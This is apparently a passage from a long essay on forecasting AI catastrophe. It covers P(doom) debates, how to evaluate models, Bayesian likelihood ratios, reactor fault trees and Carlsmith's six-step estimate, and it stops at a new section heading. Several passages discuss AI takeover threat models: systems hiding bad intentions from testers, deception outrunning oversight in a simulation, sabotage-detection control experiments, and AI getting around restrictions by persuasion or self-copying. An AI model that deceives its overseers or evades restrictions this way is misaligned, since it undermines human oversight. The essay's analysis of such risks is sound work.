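1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
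3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible, and so is any runaway growth in machine intelligence that would depend on it.

The third premise matters most for forecasting, because a society is a complex system too. Landgrebe and Smith base this premise on seven features of complex systems.

| Feature | Meaning |
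|---|---|
| Evolution | Elements come and go, new kinds of element appear, and the system's boundaries shift |
| Element-dependent interactions | What happens depends on which kinds of element meet, as with the different molecules in a cell |
| Force overlay | All four basic forces of physics typically act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the system's possible states does not reveal the path it will take |
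| Drivenness | A reliable supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences in the starting state can lead to large differences later |

Chaos alone doesn't prevent us from calculating probabilities, as the logistic map showed. Non-ergodicity and evolution are more serious obstacles. The calculation for the logistic map worked because the long-run record of one population matched the spread of a thousand populations at a single moment. In a non-ergodic system, the two don't match. An evolving system, which keeps acquiring new kinds of parts, can't be stationary.

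A system with all seven features is certainly hard to model, but Landgrebe and Smith say that the obstacle is mathematical and permanent. They compare it to the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist, but the computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. He separates an "epistemic cannot" (nobody currently knows a method) from a "logical cannot" (there can't be one), and finds that they assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They cite the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport treats as an appeal to authority. He also notes that the textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems says, contrary to their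 view, that people can understand such systems.

Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model, since people manage with incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but people don't drive that reliably either, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers do would be good enough.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon makes a related objection. Perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, he argues, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but would not have to copy anyone's brain exactly. He adds that digital systems may themselves have the seven features, since a neural network changes its own parameters during training, sometimes chaotically.

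Simon's distinction would also help someone modelling the future of AI, who only needs a realistic range of possible histories. But she has far less evidence to check that range against than meteorologists, who have seen many hurricanes.

Some evidence also counts against the claim. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith apply it to the climate, saying that reliable predictions of the world's aggregate weather for the next hundred years aren't feasible. Yet most of the past temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were right. Those projections cover decades, not a century, but a permanent mathematical barrier should have shown up in that time. Landgrebe and Smith also argue in their book that machines will never master human language. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject, though Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a system that still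 sometimes misreads a conversation hasn't mastered language.

### Whether a number means anything

Some followers of Popper and Deutsch refuse to give a P(doom). In 2024 two of them, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, both trained in machine learning, debated Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who considers AI an extinction risk. When Shapira asked for theirs, Chugg answered that any figure he gave would vary wildly from day to day and rest on a gut feeling he wouldn't defend or bet on. Masrani said that he on principle never puts numbers on his beliefs. He wouldn't even say whether the chance of humanity going extinct or being reduced to cavemen within a century was above one in a million.

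Their best point is that people will compare percentages that come from very different sources. Chugg accepts statistics on asteroids because astronomers have counted them and can explain how they move, but nobody has a comparable model of world politics. If both risks appear as percentages, a reader will naturally rank them, although one figure came from a catalogue of orbits and the other from how someone felt. Masrani therefore wants to hear the reasons and ignore the figure. Walker raises a similar point with Deutsch, citing the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage thought the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty worked only in "small worlds", where a person can think through the consequences before acting, and not in large ones, where they have to deal with problems as they arise.

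Shapira made his best point without using numbers. He said he felt as if humanity were crossing a rickety bridge, and asked whether the bridge seemed solid. Masrani said it did. Shapira then asked about an evening at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani agreed that he wouldn't have called it solid then. So Masrani's confidence comes in degrees and changes with events, which is a good part of what people mean by a subjective probability.

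A ranking is only part of a probability estimate, because it doesn't fix any numbers. Someone could get closer by asking Masrani whether civilisation is more likely to collapse this century than he is to draw the only black ball from a jar of 100, and then asking the same question with ten black balls. If he can answer both questions, he has at least a range. If he says he has no answer, he isn't contradicting himself, but he will find it hard to explain how he decides which dangers deserve money.

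Refusing to give a number also makes him harder to check. If nothing terrible happens by 2124, both "solid" and "slightly rickety" will look right. When researchers rounded numerical forecasts of world politics into a few verbal categories, the forecasts consistently became less accurate, which is some evidence that precise numbers matter in ordinary forecasting. But those forecasts concerned events whose outcomes were soon known, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk over a century.

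### What forecasters of social systems have achieved

If societies were simply unpredictable, good data and clever methods wouldn't help. The Fragile Families Challenge came close to showing that they don't help predict individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the challenge, which used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables collected up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored 160 teams against outcomes they had withheld.

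They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by a researcher who knew the field did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare between outcomes, because 21% of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff but only 6% an eviction. A score may also be poor either because the survey missed the facts that mattered or because the algorithms had too few families to learn from. Adding more families would solve only the second problem. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes by interviewing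 40 of the families at length for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

The Challenge is strong evidence against the view that a person's future can be predicted with enough data. But one family's eviction is a detail in Hayek's sense. City officials may still be able to estimate accurately how many tenants will lose their homes next year, even if they can't predict which ones.

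Long-range forecasts are harder to study, partly because people in the past often stated them too vaguely to be scored, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy observes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used an unusually good set of forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 for the probability that each of 21 candidates would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022, when all the outcomes were known, India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers, and borders had changed in 9 of the 40 cases.

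Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The last column of the table gives the score of someone who knew how often change would occur overall and used that frequency as the probability for every case.

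| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat the last column, which uses overall frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Specialists on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than other forecasters, while specialists on borders had no advantage. Errors grew with time on both subjects, about two and a half times faster for borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters could tell the cases apart. When only one of two countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists gave that country the higher probability about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for other forecasters and 50% for guessing.

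So the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead is false as a general statement, but the study gives much weaker support to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and have known warning signs, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also admit that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. The nuclear result rests on three countries, two of which count in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions. The forecasters could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one, which many people who argue about P(doom) need to do.

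Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The proliferation specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The forecasters who look best today may look that way partly because a possible catastrophe didn't happen.

### Predicting the end without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that nobody can foresee the details of how AI will develop, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it. Someone playing chess against the best computer program can predict that the program will win, but not which moves it will make, since predicting those would require playing as well as it does. Similarly, everyone knows that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can trace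 its molecules.

They then argue that AI companies grow their systems through training without understanding the result, so a superintelligence made by anything like today's methods would end up with aims its makers didn't intend. Pursuing those aims would use up things that people need to live, and the superintelligence would win any conflict with humans because it would be much better at planning and invention. They conclude that nearly every route that includes building one ends in human extinction.

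The general point about endpoints is correct, and it answers critics who jump from an unpredictable path to an unpredictable result. Whether a system has a predictable endpoint depends on the system, though. The logistic map settles into a cycle at some values of r and stays chaotic at others. We know what happens to ice because we understand heat. We know about chess because players have recorded millions of games. There is even a formula for it, in which a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score this share of the available points:

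expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%. This is an excellent forecast of the outcome. It depends on a tested link between skill and winning, in a game with fixed rules where the two players want opposite results by definition.

The chess comparison shows what would follow if an AI were an opponent and far stronger in the relevant sense, but both conditions are disputed. Respondents in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool would deny that it would be an opponent at all. Others accept that it might be one but think that running the world is more like pinball, where superior intelligence helps less. No rating scale converts a machine's advantage in reasoning into its chance of defeating a society with armies and off-switches. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for each step, and those reasons may be good,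 but the chess comparison doesn't add to them.

The claim is also hard to test. It describes what happens after someone builds a superintelligence, so another decade without one would provide very little evidence about it. If a system behaves well today, it may be too weak to cause harm or may be hiding its aims, and either explanation would leave the theory intact. The best reply is that researchers can test parts of the claim even if they can't test the whole. For instance, they can check whether training gives existing systems the aims their makers intended. For that to count as a test, supporters would have to say in advance which results would lower their confidence.

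An older forecast got the outcome roughly right but the cause wrong. In the interview with Walker, Deutsch praises a book in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring the country down, but it dissolved in 1991 without one. He may have seen that the system was brittle enough for many different shocks to break it, or he may have been lucky, and people remember him because the many authors who predicted other collapses are no longer in print.

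### What ignorance permits

If the future of AI is unknowable, it isn't obvious what anyone should do about it. In a March 2023 essay, reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He considers AI a change of the same order, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" and regards every specific scenario as unlikely. He counts existential catastrophe as one such scenario, a distant possibility among many, and concludes that it shouldn't impress us much. He adds that people who keep thinking about an open future become gloomier, because destruction is easier to imagine than the complicated workings of a world that holds together.

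Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would find it reassuring that we didn't know what to expect.

Alexander considers several ways to defend Cowen's argument. One is that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which would suggest a starting estimate near 100%, and that choosing between the two comparisons requires an argument. Another defense is to list a hundred possible futures and give each a probability of about 1%, but anyone can lengthen such a list by splitting one harmless future into ten.

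Even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, his conclusion doesn't follow. If a hundred possible futures each had a 1% chance and forty of them ended in catastrophe, P(doom) would be 40%, or 2% if only two of them did. His premise is a good reason to distrust someone who is sure how an AI takeover would unfold.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, that we should give 50% to a statement we know nothing about, has a similar weakness. At most one of these three statements can be true: AI will destroy humanity, AI will become very powerful and things will go well, and AI will never become very powerful. If we knew nothing about any of them, the rule would give each 50%, for an impossible total of 150%. The 50% comes from dividing the future into two, just as the 1% came from dividing it into a hundred. He doesn't rely on the rule for AI, where he gives a 33% chance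 of extinction after thinking about the question at length. His reply shows that ignorance can't justify confidence in safety, but it doesn't provide the evidence for 33%.

He has less to say about the practical half of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. Cowen answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. It is fair to demand that the alternative be considered too, because a government needs to compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back, and a P(doom) for AI covers only the risk of going ahead.

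But society can enter a period of radical technological change slowly or quickly. Cowen argues for going ahead with AI on the grounds that its benefits will considerably outweigh its harms, that it may extend American dominance, and that no international agreement to slow down is available. All three are forecasts about the effects or politics of a radical new technology. If nobody is good at making such forecasts, his are no more justified than the pessimists' are.

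## What makes a model evidence when it cannot be proof

In March 2023 Tyler Cowen called for radical agnosticism about where AI would lead. Two months later, on the podcast *EconTalk*, he challenged people who expect a catastrophe to show him a model of one. He said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end. People worried about COVID or climate change, he said, could point to such models. He might not like them, but he could examine their assumptions, and researchers tested them against data. For AI, he said, after about twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done."

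He wanted people who fear AI to join scientific debate instead of writing very long online essays that pile up arguments and make readers anxious. His reasons were partly political. According to the programme's description, which he reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. *Where's the foom?* records that he also asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort", that worked towards showing a fairly high risk.

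Readers can reasonably expect a model of catastrophic risk to have explicit assumptions and some connection to evidence, but not to be proven, because nobody can prove a model of an epidemic or the climate either.

### The replies to Cowen

Cowen was wrong that no model existed. Seven years earlier, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had modelled how an AI far more capable than people could cause a disaster. People who replied to Cowen suggested others, including Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and several models of AI progress. One participant objected that the models of progress end with machines automating the economy and do not model how anyone would die.

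But none of these models had passed the kind of test Cowen had in mind. Someone who models human extinction can't check a forecast against the outcome, as an epidemiologist can when forecasting next month's deaths.

Others replied that nobody could have modelled an unprecedented event in this way. One of them imagined an observer ten million years ago who suspected that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The apes lived on a different continent, a sloth could have crushed one in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The observer could have argued the case only by telling a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invented weapons. The example shows that a danger can be real when nobody has data on it, but it doesn't help anyone tell real dangers from imaginary ones, since the observer could have told a similar story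 about parrots and been wrong.

One person built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. In the simulation, AI systems at first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The builder thought it was too simple to be strong evidence, and reported that Cowen found it cool but didn't consider it actual evidence. They were probably both right, but a more complicated simulation wouldn't necessarily have been better evidence.

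### Confirmation without verification

Earth scientists had a similar argument in the early 1990s, when American officials proposed to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada and modellers tried to show that the site would be safe. People in the field often said that they had "verified" or "validated" a model, and the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model reflects how the real world behaves.

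Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of nature, meaning show that it is true. They say verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. Their example is a researcher who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but a colleague finds that she has gone out and concludes that her statement was false. He then learns that her mother has died. She had described her plan honestly but hadn't allowed for everything that could happen. Models of nature are incomplete in the same way, and they also need measurements that nobody has in full.

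A match with observations doesn't prove a model right either. If the colleague finds her at home working, it may still be sunny, and she may have stayed in because the paper was urgent. Very different models can also give the same output. Suppose a water table rises by 2 centimetres a year because rain adds 7 and wells remove 5. A hydrologist who thinks that rain adds 12 and wells remove 10 will predict the rise correctly every year until the wells close. He will then predict a rise of 12 centimetres, but the water will rise by only 7. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often cannot know that two errors have cancelled out.

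They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater forecasts with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases the modellers had fitted them to records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, although the climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked did much better than these groundwater models.

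Observations can still confirm a model to some degree. The more observations match it, and the more varied they are, the more likely its basic idea is sound. Where public safety is at stake, Oreskes and colleagues put the burden on the modeller to show how closely the model corresponds to the world. They also expect verification to be impossible for many economic and AI models, as it is for models of the Earth. So a model of AI catastrophe can't be faulted because nobody can verify it, but a lack of even slight confirmation is a serious objection.

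### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that even the phrase "confirming a model" is misleading. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, because they have simplified deliberately. If people hear that observations have confirmed the model, they may trust it on questions where those simplifications matter. Parker suggests testing a narrower claim, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a certain type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

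The definition therefore covers the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the model. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters want to know whether the surge at certain places will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate if forecasters using it would almost always get this right in a climate like today's. It might still be useless for planning sea walls for a much warmer century.

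An evaluator can sometimes reject a model from its design alone. For example, a climate model that represents the ocean as a motionless slab is useless for studying how ocean currents will change. Climate scientists also judge the same model differently for different purposes. According to the 2022 abstract of *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, they excluded some recent models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

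Direct tests are often impossible or undesirable. Engineers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether their model of how radioactive material would spread is accurate. They can check whether the model reproduces the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is only weak support if the reactor is surrounded by hills. Modellers of AI catastrophe are in a worse position because they disagree about which present-day situations resemble the one they fear.

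People also use models for purposes other than the ones they were built for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Her argument concerns models of data, but a P(doom) estimate could have a similar problem. A modeller might produce one to compare two safety policies, and a newspaper might then print the total as a forecast.

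Prediction is only one possible purpose. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen others, which include:

- explaining how something happens
- deciding which data to collect
- narrowing outcomes to a plausible range
- finding the most important uncertainties
- revealing trade-offs between policies
- showing that a popular belief conflicts with the data

Epstein tells people who distrust models that they use one themselves. Anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is running a model in their head, and nobody can check its assumptions because they aren't written down. Likewise, Cowen's view that AI catastrophe is a distant possibility depends on some picture of how the technology will develop, just as Yudkowsky's alarm does, and Cowen could write his picture down too.

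Epstein also separates explanation from prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, he says, but doesn't let anyone predict when and where they will occur. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that scientists have for centuries judged explanations by their predictions. The two views overlap, because geologists can use plate tectonics to predict that most earthquakes will happen near the edges of plates, and Epstein accepts statistical predictions of that sort. Modellers of AI risk can reasonably decline to name the year of a catastrophe, but their explanation has to rule out some futures to explain anything.

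### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to the idea that something is evidence without being proof. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

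The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true / probability of the observation if it is false

Suppose a woman thinks there was a 20% chance of rain overnight, and sees at dawn that the pavement is wet. Rain always wets the pavement, but a street-cleaning lorry also wets it on one dry night in five. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, so her odds of rain rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 5/9, or about 56%.

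If the lorry came every night, the pavement would be wet whether or not it had rained, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 20%. If a neighbour tells her that the same pavement is wet, she learns nothing new, and multiplying her odds by 5 again would wrongly take her to 86%. When two models of AI risk use the same data, treating them as separate evidence is often the same mistake.

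### When a model's output is evidence

A model's output is evidence for a catastrophe if that output is more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that isn't. This requires the output to depend on inputs that would differ between the two worlds.

Suppose a company secretly plants sabotage in its own software and measures how often its reviewers catch it. A modeller uses the measured rate to estimate whether people could keep control of a more capable AI, and the result is "high risk". Assume that this result had a 60% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who started with a 5% probability of catastrophe had odds of 1 to 19, and now has odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%. But if the modeller made up the catch rate, the result would have been the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The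 likelihood ratio is then 1, and the reader should stay at 5%, however sophisticated the mathematics is.

Nobody has a record of doomed and safe worlds from which to calculate the 60% and the 20%, so two people can accept the measurement and the rule and still disagree about how much to change their estimates. Their disagreement would at least be narrower, about how well reviewers' performance today indicates whether people will keep control later.

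This also explains what was missing from the simulation that Cowen received. If its author chose rather than measured how fast deception and oversight improve, alignment would collapse in the simulation whether or not it will collapse in reality. Adding more variables wouldn't have helped unless some of their values came from measurements.

Experts know things about AI, so their estimates may partly reflect the actual risk. However, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns that two experts often give dramatically different values for the same probability, such as 15% and 80%, while meteorologists rarely disagree that much about rain. If a modeller multiplies that probability by several others, replacing one expert with the other changes the final figure by a factor of more than five, even though nothing about AI has changed. The figure therefore mainly reflects the modeller's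 choice of expert.

A modeller can also ruin good evidence by adjusting the inputs until the answer looks right, because the answer would then have looked right whatever the truth was. Oreskes and colleagues say that models are most useful for challenging existing views, and that scientists should be suspicious when someone asks them to validate a predetermined result. A high estimate of risk is more persuasive if the modeller committed to the method in advance and that method could easily have produced a low one.

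Pure calculation seems to be an exception. In a room of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly above 50%. Someone who had guessed 10% should change their mind, although the calculation involves no new measurement. An ideal reasoner would already have known the answer, but people often fail to notice what their own beliefs imply. They can therefore learn from a model that shows a consequence they had missed, though they should be no more confident in the consequence than in the assumptions. They learn nothing if a modeller enters a 30% chance that AI escapes human control, assumes that this would always be fatal, and reports a 30% chance of catastrophe.

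### Whether an informative model is possible

It may be extremely difficult to build a model that tests the whole argument for extinction risk from AI. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A crude model can test Bob's argument, but only if it includes the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time.

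The claim they want to examine is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't specify what they value perfectly.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources.
3. People need those surroundings to survive.
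4. A sufficiently powerful AI would get around any restrictions on it.

A model can test this argument only if it includes all four parts. The AI must be able to dismantle almost anything, human extinction must be a possible outcome, and the AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people or copying itself. The model must also include the difficulty of specifying what harm is, so the modeller can't just give the AI two actions labelled "help" and "harm". Finally, the modeller must have at least tried to represent reality, since Alice and Bob can't settle their dispute by making up a speed for the Moon.

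Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse. Replacing the model with experiments is also difficult, because they might require building the systems that could cause the catastrophe. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove or refute the whole argument, but a weaker objection to collecting partial evidence. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the question into smaller, independent ones and study each with a manageable model. For instance, someone can measure how often existing AI systems get around a restriction without simulating the end of humanity. But the results still have to be combined, and people who agree about every experiment may disagree about what the results imply for a much more powerful AI.

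### What models can deliver

The least ambitious use of a model is to show that a mechanism is possible. For example, the rules of the simulation sent to Cowen allow alignment to improve for a while and then collapse. That is enough to answer the claim that a few years of improvement guarantee further improvement, but it doesn't show how likely a collapse is.

A model is more useful when it shows what follows from assumptions that people might accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for society would accept in return for faster economic growth after an AI takeover, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. The planner would pay a great deal even when the probability of catastrophe is low, across a wide range of parameter values. So a reader who puts the risk at 1% can't simply assume that spending on safety is a waste.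 The paper also concludes that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety, but that depends on how large the risk is and whether more money would reduce it, and nobody can learn either from the planner's preferences.

A model can also show which input matters most. Suppose an epidemic begins with 100 cases and each case infects 1.1 other people on average. The tenth round of infection will produce about 260 new cases. If each case infects 1.3 people instead, it will produce about 1,380, and if each infects 0.9, only about 35. Miscounting the first 100 cases by 10% changes the result by only 10%. Health officials with a limited budget should therefore measure how fast the disease spreads before they recount the early cases. A modeller of AI risk can vary her inputs in the same way, but the answer depends on the range she allows for each one, and she won't discover the importance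 of an input she treats as certain.

A model can at best provide a tested probability. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a weather service forecasts a 30% chance, people have good reason to rely on its next 30% forecast, at least in similar weather. Nobody has a record like this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and waiting won't produce one. Human extinction would leave no one to check the forecast, and another year of survival is compatible with almost any P(doom) below 100%.

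## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and putting numbers on them

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe often divide it into smaller events and give each one a probability. Engineers did the same in the 1970s for nuclear meltdowns, which had been too rare for them to estimate the risk from past accidents. The engineers could look up how often pumps and valves fail, but most of the steps towards an AI catastrophe have never happened. The final estimate can change a great deal depending on how the modeller chooses the steps and whether those steps are linked.

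### What engineers learned from reactors

An event tree starts from a fault and works forwards. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 200. The core melts only if both happen, so this sequence should cause one meltdown every 200,000 years.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if the power goes out. Each pump fails one time in 20, so if the failures are independent, both fail one time in 400. The power also goes out one time in 400. An engineer multiplies the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and adds them (as long as they are small) when any one would be enough. Adding the probabilities of the two causes gives the one in 200 chance of cooling failure used in the event tree.

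The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, combined both methods. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it for the American nuclear regulator. His team examined two plants in detail, traced the sequences of failures that could melt the core, and estimated their probabilities from equipment records and judgments about human error. They put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

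Rasmussen's team had particular trouble with failures that share a cause. If a fifth of the pump failures in the example come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the emergency cooling fails about one time in 70 instead of one in 200. The team often lacked the data to measure such links, and sometimes took the geometric mean of two extremes, complete independence and complete dependence. For these pumps, that would give a joint failure about one time in 90, a figure based on convention rather than measurement.

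In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's use of event and fault trees but concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

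The accident at Three Mile Island partly supported the study's findings. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. In the accident, a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling.

One meltdown also isn't enough to refute an estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the study, and at that rate the chance of at least one meltdown over 4,000 is about 18%. Worldwide, five reactors had melted down by the end of 2011 (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), while the study's rate implies fewer than one over the roughly 14,000 reactor-years to that date. However, the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design, and a single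 tsunami flooded the backup power for the three at Fukushima, so these aren't five independent tests of an estimate for American plants. Even at face value, the worldwide record implies that the estimate was too low by a factor of about seven, which is reasonably close for an event that nobody had been able to count.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. The steps involve systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems, which the table calls "planning systems", also make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

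| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Running product if every input is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build planning systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 32.5% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
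| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 0.85% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 0.17% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.08% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Step 6 is not certain under this definition, because someone who expected the machines to create a wonderful future might not regard losing power to them as a catastrophe.

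He bases the other figures on judgment rather than measurement. He gives step 2 only 80% because companies might manage most tasks with collections of specialised tools that don't plan. For step 3, he expects a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but he is much less sure that it would be hard to build one that is safe in the situations it will meet. He thinks ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and that hiding bad intentions from testers is a fairly specific behaviour. Step 4 requires people to have responded badly to earlier, smaller accidents. He puts step 5 below 50% because a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the defeat of humanity.

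Someone who halves every input gets 0.08%, which is 1/64 of Carlsmith's total. Each disagreement is unremarkable, since two informed people could easily give 20% and 40% for step 5. The gap is so large because all the disagreements are in the same direction. If that person were more worried than Carlsmith about some steps and less worried about others, much of the difference would cancel out. But the two clusters in Field's survey suggest that people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about others.

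Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is unstable. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also distrusts detailed visions of the future and notes that the people he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

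In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. He didn't update the six inputs in the report, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about. Someone impressed by the progress since 2021 might put step 1 at 95%, but that alone would raise the total only to 7.5%. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must also have become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes outside the six.

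### Choosing the steps

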